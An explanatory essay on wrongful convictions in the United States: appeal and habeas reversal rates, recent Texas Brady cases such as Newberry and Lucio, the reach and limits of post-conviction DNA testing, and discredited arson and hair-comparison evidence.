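The comparison is limited, however, because the matched group must include some innocent people. Their presence would narrow any gap in reversal rates, though only a large number of them could hide a large gap. The sample is also small. With roughly 120 non-capital exonerees, a true reversal rate anywhere from about 5% to 15% could have produced the observed 9%.

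More seriously, successful appeals remove people from the sample. Someone who wins an appeal and is then acquitted at a retrial rarely needs a DNA test. Suppose courts reverse 20 of every 100 wrongful convictions and half of those defendants go free for good. Of the 90 people who remain convicted or are convicted again, ten once won an appeal. A study of those 90 would find a reversal rate of 11%, not 20%. The matched cases went through no such filter, so Garrett's comparison is biased against appeals.

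Appeals may therefore favour the innocent somewhat more than his figures suggest. But about 115 of the 133 won no reversal until DNA evidence cleared them, so appeals cannot be very sensitive to innocence unless many other innocent people win their appeals and are never counted.

Garrett also found that many exonerees had difficulty getting a DNA test, and then getting relief when the result favoured them. By the time he wrote, 43 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws giving access to testing, but most of those laws were recent. Even after a favourable test, a prisoner could wait years for an official's decision, as Arthur Whitfield did in Virginia.

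### What courts found when they looked harder

Death penalty cases seem to point the other way. In a study of capital cases from 1973 to 1995, *A Broken System*, James Liebman and colleagues (2000) found that courts had overturned 68% of the death sentences they finished reviewing. Of every 100, state courts overturned 47, and federal habeas courts then overturned 21 of the remaining 53, or about 40%. State post-conviction courts most often overturned sentences because defence lawyers had been incompetent or because police or prosecutors had withheld evidence that favoured the defendant.

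This is strong evidence that intense review uncovers errors that ordinary review would miss. But most of the errors were not convictions of the wrong person. Barry Latzer and James Cauthen replied in *Capital Appeals Revisited* (2000) that most capital reversals affected only the sentence, and that courts had overturned about a quarter of the convictions.

Retrials give a better idea of how many errors were factual. According to *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000–2020*, which summarises Liebman's results, 82% of the retrials ended without a death sentence, and in 7% the defendant was found not guilty of the capital offence. If that 7% applied to all 68 reversals per 100 death sentences, about 5 of every 100 people sentenced to death would eventually have been cleared of the capital charge. That is close to the 4.1% innocence rate that Samuel Gross and colleagues estimated for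 death row. The match is partly luck, because Liebman's retrial figures cover only some of the reversals, a jury can acquit a guilty person, and someone cleared of capital murder may still be guilty of a lesser crime. Still, the 68% reversal rate and the 4.1% innocence rate are much less contradictory than they look.

Federal success rates fell after the 1996 Act. David Dow and Eric Freedman found that about 12% of death row prisoners who filed federal habeas applications between 2000 and early 2007 won relief. The rate was less than 2% in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal region that includes Virginia, less than 4% in the Fifth, which includes Texas, and about 35% in the Ninth, which includes California. State courts in those regions may differ in how many errors they leave uncorrected, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than seventeen to one. Much of a prisoner's chance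 must depend on which judges hear the case.

Prisoners without a death sentence succeed far less often. Nancy King and colleagues (2007) studied nearly 2,400 non-capital habeas cases in federal trial courts and found that about one in 300 succeeded. Most of the prisoners in the study had no lawyer.

The best recent figures for a single state come from Texas, where *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000–2020* followed all 282 people who arrived on death row from 2000 to 2019:

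| Stage of review | Cases decided | Prisoner won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | 262 | 15 | 5.7% |
| State habeas | 214 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Federal habeas | 151 | 1 | 0.7% |

(The study also gives the number of completed direct appeals as 264.)

At these rates, someone who went through all three stages would have about a 12% chance of winning, compared with 68% in Liebman's period. In six of the 27 successes in the state courts, the prisoner won because the Constitution bars the execution of people who have intellectual disabilities or who were under 18 at the time of the crime. Those grounds have nothing to do with the trial's accuracy.

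The study concludes that constitutional rights have become harder to vindicate, but does not claim to prove that the 1996 Act was the cause. The Act cannot be the whole explanation, because it governs federal courts and the Texas success rate is also low in the state courts. Trials may also have improved as states gave capital defendants better lawyers. The reversal rates alone can't show whether trials had fewer errors or courts became less willing to correct them. The study's best evidence that courts became less willing is that the Supreme Court repeatedly rebuked the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals and the Fifth Circuit during those years for reading its death penalty decisions too narrowly.

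A prisoner who wins in the Fifth Circuit may also lose there later. *Fifth Circuit reaffirms Brittany Holberg's death sentence* (Runnels, 2026) reports that a three-judge panel ruled for Holberg in 2025, but the court upheld her Texas conviction in August 2026.

### Newberry and Lucio

Two Texas prisoners came before the courts in 2026 after prosecutors and the judge who examined the new evidence had agreed that they should get relief. Garrett's exonerees mostly lacked such support. Both prisoners relied on *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), which requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favourable to the defence. To win, a prisoner must show that the prosecution suppressed such evidence and that it was material, meaning that there is a reasonable probability it would have changed the outcome.

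In 1997 a jury in Cooke County convicted Michael Newberry of the capital murder of Granville Hanks. The charge was capital because prosecutors said Newberry and another man, Deon Moore, had set out to rob Hanks. Newberry's defence was that Moore had acted alone. Many years later, Newberry's lawyers found grand jury transcripts in the prosecution's files that the defence had never received. In them, Moore said he had no idea there would be a robbery and thought they were going to sell drugs.

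The county's current district attorney told the US Supreme Court that the trial prosecutor had deliberately withheld this evidence (Warren, 2026, *Respondent's Brief in Opposition to Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). That prosecutor, now a judge, testified that she didn't think she had to disclose Moore's account because it incriminated Newberry. Even if Moore told the truth, Newberry might be guilty of murder, but the jury could then have convicted him of a lesser crime, an option it did not have at the trial.

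A judge appointed to hear the case recommended a new trial. In September 2025 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals refused, with one judge dissenting. In a short order, the court said only that it had independently reviewed the entire record and found that Newberry had not met his burden of proof. It did not mention that the prosecution had conceded the point. Warren could not find an earlier case in which that court had denied relief when both the prosecution and the trial court supported a *Brady* claim.

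On 22 June 2026 the justices set aside the Texas court's decision. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) explains this in only one sentence, which sends the case back "for further consideration in light of the position asserted by Texas" in Warren's brief. The justices did not rule that the prosecutor had broken the *Brady* rule or that Newberry should have a new trial. Nguyen (2026) reported in *SCOTUS orders Texas court to reconsider man's murder conviction* that Newberry remained in prison.

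Three months later the Texas court refused relief to Melissa Lucio, this time giving its reasons. A jury had sentenced Lucio to death in 2008 for killing her two-year-old daughter Mariah, who died of a head injury and had bruises over her body. Lucio said that Mariah had fallen down a flight of stairs two days earlier. Police questioned Lucio for about five hours on the night of the death, and prosecutors presented some of her statements as a confession. *Melissa Lucio stays on Texas death row* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Death Penalty Information Center, a research group, counted 86 spoken denials before those statements.

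In 2022, the Court of Criminal Appeals stopped Lucio's execution two days before it was scheduled and told the trial court to examine four claims, which concerned withheld evidence, false testimony, new scientific evidence under the state's changed-science law, and actual innocence. The withheld material included an account from another of her children who had seen Mariah fall. The district attorney joined Lucio's lawyers in proposing findings that the prosecution had withheld evidence.

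In 2024, Judge Arturo Nelson of the 138th Judicial District Court of Cameron County, who had presided over Lucio's trial, recommended overturning her conviction. He wrote in the court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* that he had independently evaluated the evidence and agreed with both parties. Later that year he also found her innocent, concluding that clear and convincing evidence showed no rational juror could convict her.

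On 24 September 2026 the higher court rejected all four claims by five votes to four. Brown gives the fullest account of the grounds. The majority said that it was the ultimate factfinder in habeas cases and that the prosecution's concession did not bind it. It rejected all of Nelson's findings, saying that they gave only Lucio's reading of the evidence and often lacked support. It also noted that he had held no hearing with witnesses when the case returned to him a second time. On the *Brady* claim, it held that Lucio had not shown that the evidence was suppressed or material. The court dismissed five further claims as an abuse of the writ, without considering their merits.

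One of the dissenters, Judge David Newell, criticised the majority for ignoring the prosecution's concession, according to *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down* (Runnels, 2026). The majority had a reasonable point that a court should not simply accept what the parties agree on, since the public also has an interest in upholding a correct conviction. Judge Bert Richardson, who voted with the majority, argued in a 132-page opinion that a clotting disorder could not by itself explain the bruises. The district attorney has since said he will seek to carry out the sentence, so his earlier concession may be weaker evidence of innocence than it seemed.

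The ruling does not establish whether Mariah fell or someone beat her. Nelson and the five judges in the majority examined much the same material and drew opposite conclusions, and one more vote would have reversed the result. In a similar case, *Ex parte Carmen Mejia* (2026), the same court, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, overturned Mejia's convictions for felony murder and injury to a child on the ground that she was innocent.

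ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death row* (2026) reported that Lucio's lawyers plan to go to federal court. She has already lost once in federal habeas corpus proceedings, so they will first need an appeals court's permission to file again. If they get it, the 1996 Act will generally require the federal judge to presume that the Court of Criminal Appeals' findings of fact are correct, rather than Nelson's.

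## How far can DNA testing reach?

In Garrett's study, most of the innocent people who appealed lost, largely because the judges were reviewing the same evidence that had misled the juries. A DNA test produces new evidence that does not depend on what any witness said at trial.

In 1977 Cathleen Crowell, a sixteen-year-old from a Chicago suburb, told police that a stranger had raped her, and two years later a jury convicted Gary Dotson. In 1985 she said she had invented the attack because she feared she was pregnant by her boyfriend. The trial judge found her original testimony more believable and refused a new trial. The governor didn't believe the retraction either, although he shortened Dotson's sentence. In 1988 a laboratory tested semen from her clothing and found that it could not be Dotson's but could be the boyfriend's. An Illinois court vacated the conviction on 14 August 1989. Samuel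 Gross and his colleagues, whose study of 340 exonerations came up in *Kansas v. Marsh*, describe Dotson as the first person cleared by DNA identification.

A retraction is hard to weigh because the witness has given two incompatible accounts, and people sometimes withdraw true accusations out of pity, fear or family pressure. The semen stain let the court choose between Crowell's accounts without judging her honesty.

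### What a laboratory compares

To compare two samples, a laboratory counts how many times a short sequence of DNA repeats at each of about twenty standard places in the genome. Everyone inherits one copy of each place from each parent, so each place gives a pair of numbers, such as 12 and 15. If the stain shows 12 and 15 and the suspect has 11 and 14, someone else left the stain. One clear difference is normally enough to rule out a suspect if the sample is in good condition and comes from one person. Analysts must be more careful with mixtures and decayed samples, in which some of the numbers may be missing.

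A match is harder to interpret, because two people can share a pair of numbers by chance. If a fifth of the copies in the population have 12 repeats and a quarter have 15, the share of people with that pair is

2 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 10%

The 2 is there because either parent could have supplied either number. If the pair of numbers at each of the twenty places were this common and independent of the others, the chance of an unrelated person matching at all twenty would be 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion.

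Excluding a suspect requires none of this arithmetic, so a crude test was enough in Dotson's case. The test examined a single gene with a few common types. Many men share each type, so a match would have proved little, but Dotson's type did not match, which ruled him out.

### When an exclusion doesn't prove innocence

How far an exclusion points to innocence depends on how certain it is that the offender left the stain.

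Suppose again that the odds of guilt after the trial are 19 to 1. The table compares a retraction with three exclusions, using invented but plausible probabilities.

| New evidence | Chance of it if he is innocent | Chance of it if he is guilty | Likelihood ratio favouring innocence | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The accuser withdraws her account | 10% | 2% | 5 | 79% |
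| Exclusion, and only the attacker could have left the semen | About 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| Exclusion, but a consensual partner may have left it | About 100% | 30% | 3.3 | 85% |
| Exclusion, but either of two attackers may have left it | About 100% | 50% | 2 | 90% |

The last three rows have the same laboratory result, an exclusion. In the second row, a guilty man could be excluded only through something like a swapped sample. In the third and fourth rows, he could be excluded for an ordinary reason, so the exclusion is weaker evidence than the retraction.

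Investigators can often find out whether the DNA came from a consensual partner. They can test the victim's partner, or search a database for the man whose DNA it is. If it belongs to a convicted rapist whom the victim had never met, consensual sex is almost ruled out as an explanation. The real offender had been identified in the cases of 180 exonerees, about half the total, by August 2018, according to the Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States (1989–2020)*, and 137 exonerees had benefited from a database match.

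Crimes with several offenders can be harder to resolve with DNA. Ruben Gutierrez is on death row in Texas for the 1998 murder of Escolastica Harrison, whose killers stabbed her with two screwdrivers. He admits that he and two accomplices planned to rob her home, but says he was not inside and expected it to be empty. Even if none of the DNA from the scene is his, he could still be guilty of capital murder as a party to the robbery. But the absence of his DNA could matter a great deal to his sentence, because a Texas jury can impose death only on someone who killed, intended to kill or anticipated a killing.

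Contamination can make an exclusion look stronger than it is. In Marcellus Williams's case, tests on the murder weapon, a knife, found other people's DNA and none of his. But some of that DNA came from officials who had handled the knife without gloves, including the trial prosecutor, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Three U.S. Supreme Court Justices Decry Inexplicable Texas Refusal to Test DNA* (2026). Their handling left the knife of little use for identifying who had held it, though it did not make Williams any more likely to be guilty. Missouri's supreme court held that he had not proved his innocence, and the state executed him in September 2024.

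A match also doesn't prove by itself that the person who left the DNA committed the crime. Jeff Prible's semen was in the mouth of one of the victims of a Houston shooting, and he said they had had consensual sex. His DNA profile alone could not establish when he had left the semen, so the prosecution needed the jury to believe that it was close to the time of the killing. *A True-Crime Star's Lurid Claims Sent a Man to Die* (Segura and Smith, September 2026) reported that the DNA expert at Prible's trial had accused the prosecutor, Kelly Siegler, of using his testimony in an "inflammatory" way.

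### From Gary Dotson to 455 cases

Duke University's Wilson Center for Science and Justice now lists 455 people in the United States exonerated by DNA testing. The yearly counts up to 2014 come from *Innocence Project: DNA Exonerations, 1989–2014* (West and Meterko, 2016), which includes a case only if DNA was central to proving innocence.

| Years | DNA exonerations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
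| 1989–1994 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 1995–1999 | 46 | 9.2 |
| 2000–2004 | 92 | 18.4 |
| 2005–2009 | 92 | 18.4 |
| 2010–2014 | 74 | 14.8 |

DNA exonerations peaked in 2002, at 25. The Innocence Project's total had reached 375 by 2020, which implies only about eight a year after 2014. The Wilson Center then added 80 in its first full update since 2020. Its announcement gives no yearly figures, and some of the 80 may be older cases that the list had missed, so the increase may not reflect a recovery. Counting those 80, the average since 2014 is roughly a dozen a year, well below the peak.

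DNA cases have also become a smaller share of exonerations. At the end of 2014, the 325 DNA exonerations equalled 21% of the 1,529 exonerations that the National Registry of Exonerations had recorded. By the end of 2025, the totals were 455 and 3,754, or about 12%. Mass exonerations in drug cases account for part of the fall, but the decline began before most of them. A National Registry of Exonerations (2013) update, using a broader count of DNA cases, reported a drop from 35% to 33% during 2012.

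DNA exonerations are a very unusual selection of convictions. Of the 325 up to 2014, 91% involved a sexual assault, sometimes with a murder, which is far above the share among felony convictions generally. In 71% of the cases, the victim and the exoneree were strangers. These figures are unsurprising because DNA is most useful when the attacker has left semen and the only dispute is who he was.

About 70% of the crimes for which the exonerees were convicted took place before 1990, when DNA results were rarely available before trial, and only 11% took place after 1995. The exonerees had spent almost 14 years in prison on average.

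Most death-row exonerations have depended on something other than DNA testing, even though lawyers search hardest in those cases. In their 2014 study of death sentences, Gross and colleagues noted that post-conviction DNA testing accounted for 18 of the 142 death-row exonerations since 1973, or 13%. Many murders leave no biological trace that must have come from the killer.

### Tests that confirmed guilt

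Roger Coleman insisted until his execution in Virginia in 1992 that he had not raped and murdered his sister-in-law, and many people believed him. In 2006 Governor Mark Warner arranged a new DNA test of semen from the case, and it matched Coleman. In Texas, Ricky McGinn won a reprieve in 2000 so that a laboratory could test evidence from the rape and murder of his stepdaughter. The results implicated him, and the state executed him three months later.

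Nobody keeps a national list of such results like the ones the Wilson Center and the Registry keep for exonerations. The best-known figures are old ones from the Innocence Project, which said that among clients whose cases it had completed, testing cleared about 43%, confirmed the guilt of about 42% and was inconclusive for the remaining 15%.

Some guilty prisoners evidently ask for tests, perhaps because they hope the sample has decayed or have little to lose. But the 43% is far higher than the rate in Virginia's untargeted testing, where 29 of 231 conclusive results in sexual assault cases supported exoneration. The odds of innocence were about 1 to 7 in Virginia and about even among the Innocence Project's conclusive results. A prisoner's claim that had passed screening by the organisation's lawyers therefore seems to have raised the odds of innocence about sevenfold. The comparison is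 rough, since the crimes and the states differ, but it suggests that screened claims are worth testing and that an unscreened claim is weak evidence of innocence.

The confirmations also make the exclusions more credible, because they show that the tests did not simply favour whoever had asked for them.

### Lost evidence

Alan Newton spent more than a decade asking for a test of swabs from a 1984 rape in the Bronx, and officials repeatedly told him that the evidence was lost or destroyed. The swabs still existed, and the test results cleared him in 2006. West and Meterko count at least 28 exonerations that lawyers nearly abandoned because they believed the evidence was lost or destroyed. They also found that about a quarter of the cases the Innocence Project closed between 2004 and 2010 ended because the evidence could not be found or had been destroyed. The people in those cases do not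 appear in the statistics as either innocent or guilty.

Sandra Hemme's conviction could easily have stood. A Missouri court cleared her because of undisclosed evidence that implicated a police officer. According to the Innocence Project's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), its lawyers first wanted DNA testing but found that almost all the physical evidence was gone. The undisclosed evidence turned up only because they kept investigating.

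The Constitution gives prisoners little protection against such losses. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police had failed to refrigerate the clothing of a ten-year-old boy whom a man had abducted and molested. The Supreme Court held that losing or spoiling potentially useful evidence does not violate the defendant's rights unless the police acted in bad faith. Larry Youngblood went back to prison. In 2000 a better test of a surviving swab excluded him, and the DNA later matched another man.

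Since 2004, federal law has required the government to keep biological evidence, with some exceptions, while a federal prisoner is serving a sentence. State rules vary in which crimes they cover and how long evidence must be kept. Most of the crimes behind the DNA exonerations took place before any of these rules existed.

### Permission to test

Even when the evidence survives, the prisoner needs access to it. In *District Attorney's Office v. Osborne* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that there is no free-standing constitutional right to a DNA test after conviction. An Alaska jury had convicted William Osborne of a sexual assault, based partly on an early test that about one in six black men would have matched. He offered to pay for a modern test, and the state conceded that it could settle whether the semen was his. Chief Justice John Roberts praised the "unparalleled ability"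 of DNA testing to clear the innocent and identify the guilty, but left the rules to legislatures. Osborne was not an ideal test case, because his trial lawyer had declined a more precise test for fear of the result and he had since confessed to a parole board.

Every state now has a law on access to DNA testing. After *Osborne*, a prisoner can challenge such a law in federal court only by showing that its procedure is fundamentally unfair.

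To get a DNA test in Texas, a prisoner must show that he probably would not have been convicted if the result had favoured him. Courts therefore assume a favourable result and weigh it against the trial evidence, some of which may be false. They refused Gutierrez twice, reasoning that a favourable result would still leave him guilty as a party to the robbery. He sued the district attorney, Luis Saenz, and a federal trial judge agreed that the law was unfair because it allowed prisoners to challenge a death sentence but denied them the DNA test they might need to do so. The Fifth Circuit then ruled that Gutierrez could not sue, because Saenz would probably refuse the test whatever a court declared.

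In July 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court halted Gutierrez's execution twenty minutes before it was due. In June 2025, it reversed the Fifth Circuit in *Gutierrez v. Saenz*. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that a prisoner keeps the right to challenge the reasons a prosecutor has given for refusing a test, even if the prosecutor could find another. The ruling let Gutierrez continue his lawsuit but did not order a test, and the case went back to the Fifth Circuit.

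That may be worth little, as the case of another Texas prisoner shows. David Wood is on death row for murdering six women and girls in 1987. Four days after deciding *Gutierrez*, the Supreme Court told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider his case too. In *Wood v. Patton* (August 2025), Judge Jerry Smith accepted that Wood could sue but dismissed the claim.

Wood argued that the right to testing was an illusion, because the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals had refused testing in all 23 appeals it decided over fifteen years. Smith answered that the court had given many reasons for its refusals, and that trial judges had granted some tests in the same period, including one on three items in Wood's own case. That test found another man's DNA on one item, but the trial judge thought this was not enough to change the verdict. Wood later asked for tests on well over a hundred more items, and the Texas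 courts accused him of delay.

Smith's answer is sound but incomplete. Although 23 refusals don't prove that the court would refuse everyone, they suggest that the odds are poor. If the court granted one appeal in five, 23 refusals in a row would occur less than 1% of the time, and if it granted one in ten, about 9% of the time. The Supreme Court declined to hear Wood's case again.

### Rodney Reed's belt

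In March 2026 the Supreme Court also declined to hear an appeal from Rodney Reed, who since 2014 has sought a DNA test of the belt used to strangle Stacey Stites. Texas allows testing only if nobody has tampered with the evidence or altered it in any material respect. Its courts found that the belt was contaminated because lawyers, court staff and possibly jurors had handled it without gloves. The Fifth Circuit upheld the rule, reasoning that the state has to store evidence somehow and that procedures after conviction need not be as generous as those at trial.

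Sotomayor (2026), dissenting with two colleagues in *Reed v. Goertz*, thought the lower court had overlooked Reed's best argument, that laboratories can now get reliable results from contaminated objects. A former lead forensic scientist for the state had said that the state's analysts could include or exclude Reed with more than 95% accuracy even in the worst case they could still interpret. According to Reed's lawyers, Texas prosecutors regularly use results from contaminated evidence to win convictions.

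The test might settle less than the dissent suggests. Reed says the killer was Stites's fiancé, a police officer named Jimmy Fennell. But Fennell's DNA could be on her belt whether or not he killed her. Finding out whether Reed's DNA is there would be more informative, because the killer pulled the belt with great force for three or four minutes. There is also substantial evidence against Reed. His semen was in Stites's body, which he explains by an affair, and forensic evidence linked him to other sexual assaults. None of this is a good reason to leave the belt untested. A clear result could strengthen or weaken the case against Reed, and he has offered to pay for the test.

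### Fewer old cases and better methods

Laboratories now test suspects' DNA before trial in most cases where it could matter, so fewer innocent people go to prison for the kind of crime that led to the first DNA exonerations. Fewer old cases remain to be tested as well, because prisoners die or finish their sentences and evidence disappears. The Innocence Project, which became known for its DNA cases, reported two exonerations in its 2025 annual report, and neither depended on a DNA result.

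Better methods, however, extend the reach of DNA testing. The earliest tests needed a fairly large, well-preserved stain, while current ones can work with a few dozen cells. In May 2025 the Court of Appeal in London quashed Peter Sullivan's conviction for the 1986 murder of Diane Sindall, after he had spent 38 years in prison. When he applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission in 2008, forensic scientists advised that a new test was very unlikely to produce a profile. By 2024 they could get one from semen on Sindall's body, and it did not match Sullivan. Police also ruled out Sindall's fiancé as the source. Jesse Eldridge's lawyers in Dallas had a similar experience with the fingernail evidence.

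More sensitive tests also pick up DNA that reached the scene innocently. In 2012 police in California charged Lukis Anderson with murder after finding his DNA under the victim's fingernails. He had been drunk in hospital when the victim was killed. The paramedics who took him there later treated the victim and probably carried his DNA with them. This kind of transfer can also benefit a prisoner whose DNA doesn't match the sample, if a court mistakes a paramedic's or a lawyer's DNA for the killer's.

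Genetic genealogy helps when no police database contains the person who left the sample. A laboratory reads several hundred thousand points across the genome and compares them with profiles that people have uploaded to family-history sites. The amount of shared DNA might indicate a third cousin. Genealogists then build family trees from public records until they find someone of the right age who lived in the right place, and police compare that person's DNA with the sample using an ordinary DNA test.

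When prosecutors have explained away DNA that excludes a defendant, genetic genealogy can help clear him by identifying whose DNA it is. DNA from a 1996 murder in Idaho was not Christopher Tapp's, but a jury convicted him after he confessed to taking part with others. In 2019 genealogists led police to Brian Dripps, who matched the DNA and confessed, and a judge cleared Tapp. In Austin, Texas, two men went to prison for killing four girls at a yogurt shop in 1991. Courts overturned their convictions on other grounds. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2009 after DNA excluded the men, but did not accept that they were innocent. In September 2025 police announced that the DNA belonged to Robert Brashers, a serial killer who had died in 1999 and whom genealogists had identified in another case.

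Hair may turn out to be even more useful. Shed hairs often have no root, and laboratories could once read only their mitochondrial DNA, which everyone in the same maternal line shares. They can now piece together the short fragments of nuclear DNA that survive in the shaft. A New York judge allowed prosecutors to use this method in the Gilgo Beach murder case in September 2025. Many old convictions relied on hairs that an examiner had compared under a microscope, and laboratories could test any that are still on their slides.

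New cases keep arriving. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Texas Death Row Prisoner's Appeal Highlights New DNA and Fingerprint Evidence* (2026) reported in November that Darlie Routier, whom a Texas jury sentenced to death nearly thirty years ago over the murder of her young sons, has an appeal that relies on such evidence. But the stock of old material worth testing stops growing once laboratories test properly at the start. Most likely, difficult old cases will keep emerging for a long time, perhaps ten or so a year, with an occasional jump when a method like hair sequencing becomes cheap.

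### Crimes that leave no DNA

Eyewitnesses can misidentify strangers in robberies as well as in rapes, but West and Meterko point out that a robber usually leaves nothing to test, so nobody discovers the mistake. Suppose that courts convict 1,000 people of rape and 5,000 of robbery on eyewitness testimony, and that 5% of each group are innocent. That makes 50 innocent people convicted of rape and 250 convicted of robbery. Perfect DNA testing of every rape case would clear the 50 but leave the 250 wrongful robbery convictions, five-sixths of the total, in place.

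The 5% is invented, and we can't get the real figure from the exonerations because they don't show how many eyewitnesses in other cases were right. Robbery cases may also differ from rape cases, for example in how long the victim sees the offender or whether police find the stolen property, so errors could be more or less common in them. But eyewitnesses are unlikely to be reliable only in the cases that nobody can check.

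Confessions support a similar inference. More than 100 of the 455 exonerees had falsely confessed, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice, and nearly all of those confessions contained details that prosecutors said only the offender could have known. In a case without DNA, a court would normally treat such details as strong proof of guilt. But the exonerations show that an innocent person's confession can contain them too, most likely because the police revealed them during questioning.

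The inference weakens as cases differ more from these. Only 10% of the DNA exonerees up to 2014 had pleaded guilty, compared with about 95% of people convicted of felonies, so we can learn little from the list about ordinary guilty pleas. We can learn even less about fraud, or about deaths that a doctor wrongly classified as murder. In those cases nobody disputes who was present, and a court can discover the mistake only if someone re-examines the expert's opinion.

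## What happens to old convictions when forensic science changes?

In some trials, an expert's testimony is the only proof that a crime took place. If scientists later reject the expert's method, every conviction that depended on it becomes doubtful, so a single study could in principle expose hundreds of wrong verdicts.

A discredited method leaves a court in a harder position than a DNA exclusion does. Suppose that, without expert evidence, jurors would put the odds that a father burned down his own house at 1 to 3, or 25%. A fire investigator tells them that marks on the floor prove arson, and they treat this as a likelihood ratio of 60. The odds rise to 20 to 1, about 95%, and they convict. Scientists then find that accidental fires leave the same marks just as often as arson does. The true ratio is 1, so the odds fall back to 1 to 3. No jury should convict at 25%, but the father can't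 prove his innocence either. Whether he gets out depends on whether the court requires him to prove his innocence or only to show that a jury should no longer convict him.

### Fire patterns

Until the 1990s, most fire investigators learned to interpret fire damage from older investigators, and few had burned a house to check what they were taught. They testified that puddle-shaped burns on a floor showed where someone had poured petrol, and that a fine web of cracks in a window ("crazed glass") meant a fuel-fed fire had heated it unusually fast.

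In 1991, prosecutors in Jacksonville, Florida, tested the account of Gerald Lewis, whom they had charged over a fire that killed six people. Lewis said the fire had started on a couch, so their experts furnished a similar house nearby and lit the couch without using any fuel. In about five minutes the room reached flashover, when hot gas under the ceiling radiates enough heat to ignite everything below almost at once. The floor then burned in irregular patches that looked as if someone had poured petrol on it. The prosecutors dropped the charges.

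John Lentini, one of those experts, later found crazed glass in houses that a wildfire had destroyed in the hills above Oakland. He and his colleagues could produce the same cracks in a laboratory by spraying hot glass with water, as firefighters do. In 1992 the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes US fire codes, issued NFPA 921, a guide that warned investigators against relying on many of the old signs.

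Investigators also turned out to be poor at identifying where a fire had started in a room after flashover. In a 2005 exercise in Las Vegas, federal instructors let two rooms burn for about two minutes past flashover and asked 53 investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. For each room, three of the 53 chose the correct quarter. Random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers per room.

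Officials applied this knowledge unevenly to old convictions. In February 2004 Texas executed Cameron Todd Willingham for a 1991 house fire that killed his three daughters. A deputy state fire marshal had told the jury about pour patterns and crazed glass. The fire scientist Gerald Hurst wrote a report disputing this evidence, and Willingham's lawyer sent it to the governor's office shortly before the execution. Eight months later Texas released Ernest Willis, whom a jury had sentenced to death on similar testimony. A federal judge had overturned Willis's conviction on other grounds, and a new prosecutor then consulted Hurst before deciding whether to retry him. The case against Willingham also included an informant's statement that Willingham had confessed in jail, though the informant later gave conflicting accounts.

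Prosecution experts testified that Han Tak Lee had spread more than sixty gallons of fuel around the Pennsylvania cabin where his daughter died in 1989. A federal court threw out his conviction in 2014.

Ed Graf's case shows that overturning a conviction may not settle whether the defendant was guilty. A Texas jury convicted him in 1988 of burning his two stepsons to death in a shed. The Court of Criminal Appeals ordered a new trial in 2013 because of the fire evidence. In 2014, while the second jury was deliberating, Graf pleaded guilty in a deal that let him leave prison within days. Either a guilty man or an innocent one who feared dying in prison might have taken that deal.

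Nobody has reviewed a national sample of arson trials, so there is no count of the convictions that depended on the old signs of arson, or of how many of them courts have overturned. After the Willingham controversy, the Texas fire marshal's office and the Innocence Project of Texas screened hundreds of old arson cases and chose only a small number for close study. Many of the rest probably had different evidence of arson, such as a laboratory finding of petrol.

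### Hairs under a microscope

Hair examiners compared a hair from the crime scene with about fifty from the suspect, looking at more than twenty features such as colour and thickness. An examiner could declare the crime-scene hair "consistent" with the suspect's even if none of the fifty shared all its features (Cole, Paredes and colleagues, 2023, *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*). Nobody knew how many other people's hair would also have counted as consistent.

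Some examiners invented figures for the chance that two people's hair would match. At the Montana trial of Jimmy Ray Bromgard in 1987, the director of the state crime laboratory put the chance of a coincidental match at one in a hundred each for head hair and pubic hair, and multiplied them to get one in ten thousand. He had no data for either figure. DNA testing cleared Bromgard in 2002.

Suppose an innocent man's hair would look consistent with the hair in evidence one time in four. Jurors who start with odds of guilt of 1 to 4 should then end at even odds. If they believe the chance is only one in ten thousand, they would end at 2,500 to 1 in favor of guilt.

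The FBI started testing mitochondrial DNA from hairs in 1996, which let it check its examiners' work. Max Houck and Bruce Budowle reported in 2002 that, of 80 hairs examiners had associated with a particular person, DNA testing showed that 9 came from someone else.

A full review of testimony began only in 2012, after DNA had cleared three men in cases where three different FBI examiners had testified. The FBI and the Justice Department worked with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). The four organisations agreed that an examiner could properly say that a person might be the source of a hair, as one member of a group of unknown size. They counted testimony as erroneous if the examiner

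- stated or implied that the hair came from one person and nobody else,
- gave a probability or said how rare such a match was, or
- cited the many hairs he had compared in his career as a reason to trust the match.

Reviewers selected cases from before 2000 in which the FBI had linked a hair to someone who was later convicted and no laboratory had done a DNA test. They then read the trial transcripts, or the laboratory reports where they had no transcript. Cole and colleagues pieced the results together from two sets of figures:

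| | March 2015 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases involving FBI hair comparison | 21,700 | 23,557 |
| Cases that fitted the criteria | about 3,000 | 3,499 |
| Trial transcripts assessed | 268 | 484 |
| Transcripts with erroneous testimony | 257 (96%) | 450 (93%) |
| Laboratory reports assessed | – | 1,729 |
| Reports with erroneous statements | – | 856 (50%) |

At least 35 of the defendants in the 2015 group had received death sentences, and examiners had made errors in 33 of those cases. States had already executed nine of the 33, and five more had died on death row, according to the Innocence Project's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a copy of the joint press release.

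The 96% refers to exaggerated testimony, but headlines treated it as a measure of how often hair comparison was wrong. An examiner can exaggerate the value of a real match, even when the defendant is guilty. As Cole and colleagues point out, the figure is compatible with any rate of false matches from 0% to 100%.

The bigger obstacle to finding innocent people is that a search for exaggerated testimony would miss cases in which the examiner didn't exaggerate. When state and local examiners gave hair evidence against people who were later exonerated, 61% of their testimony was "appropriate" by the FBI's standard. In those cases the examiners said only that the hairs were similar or consistent, and juries convicted anyway.

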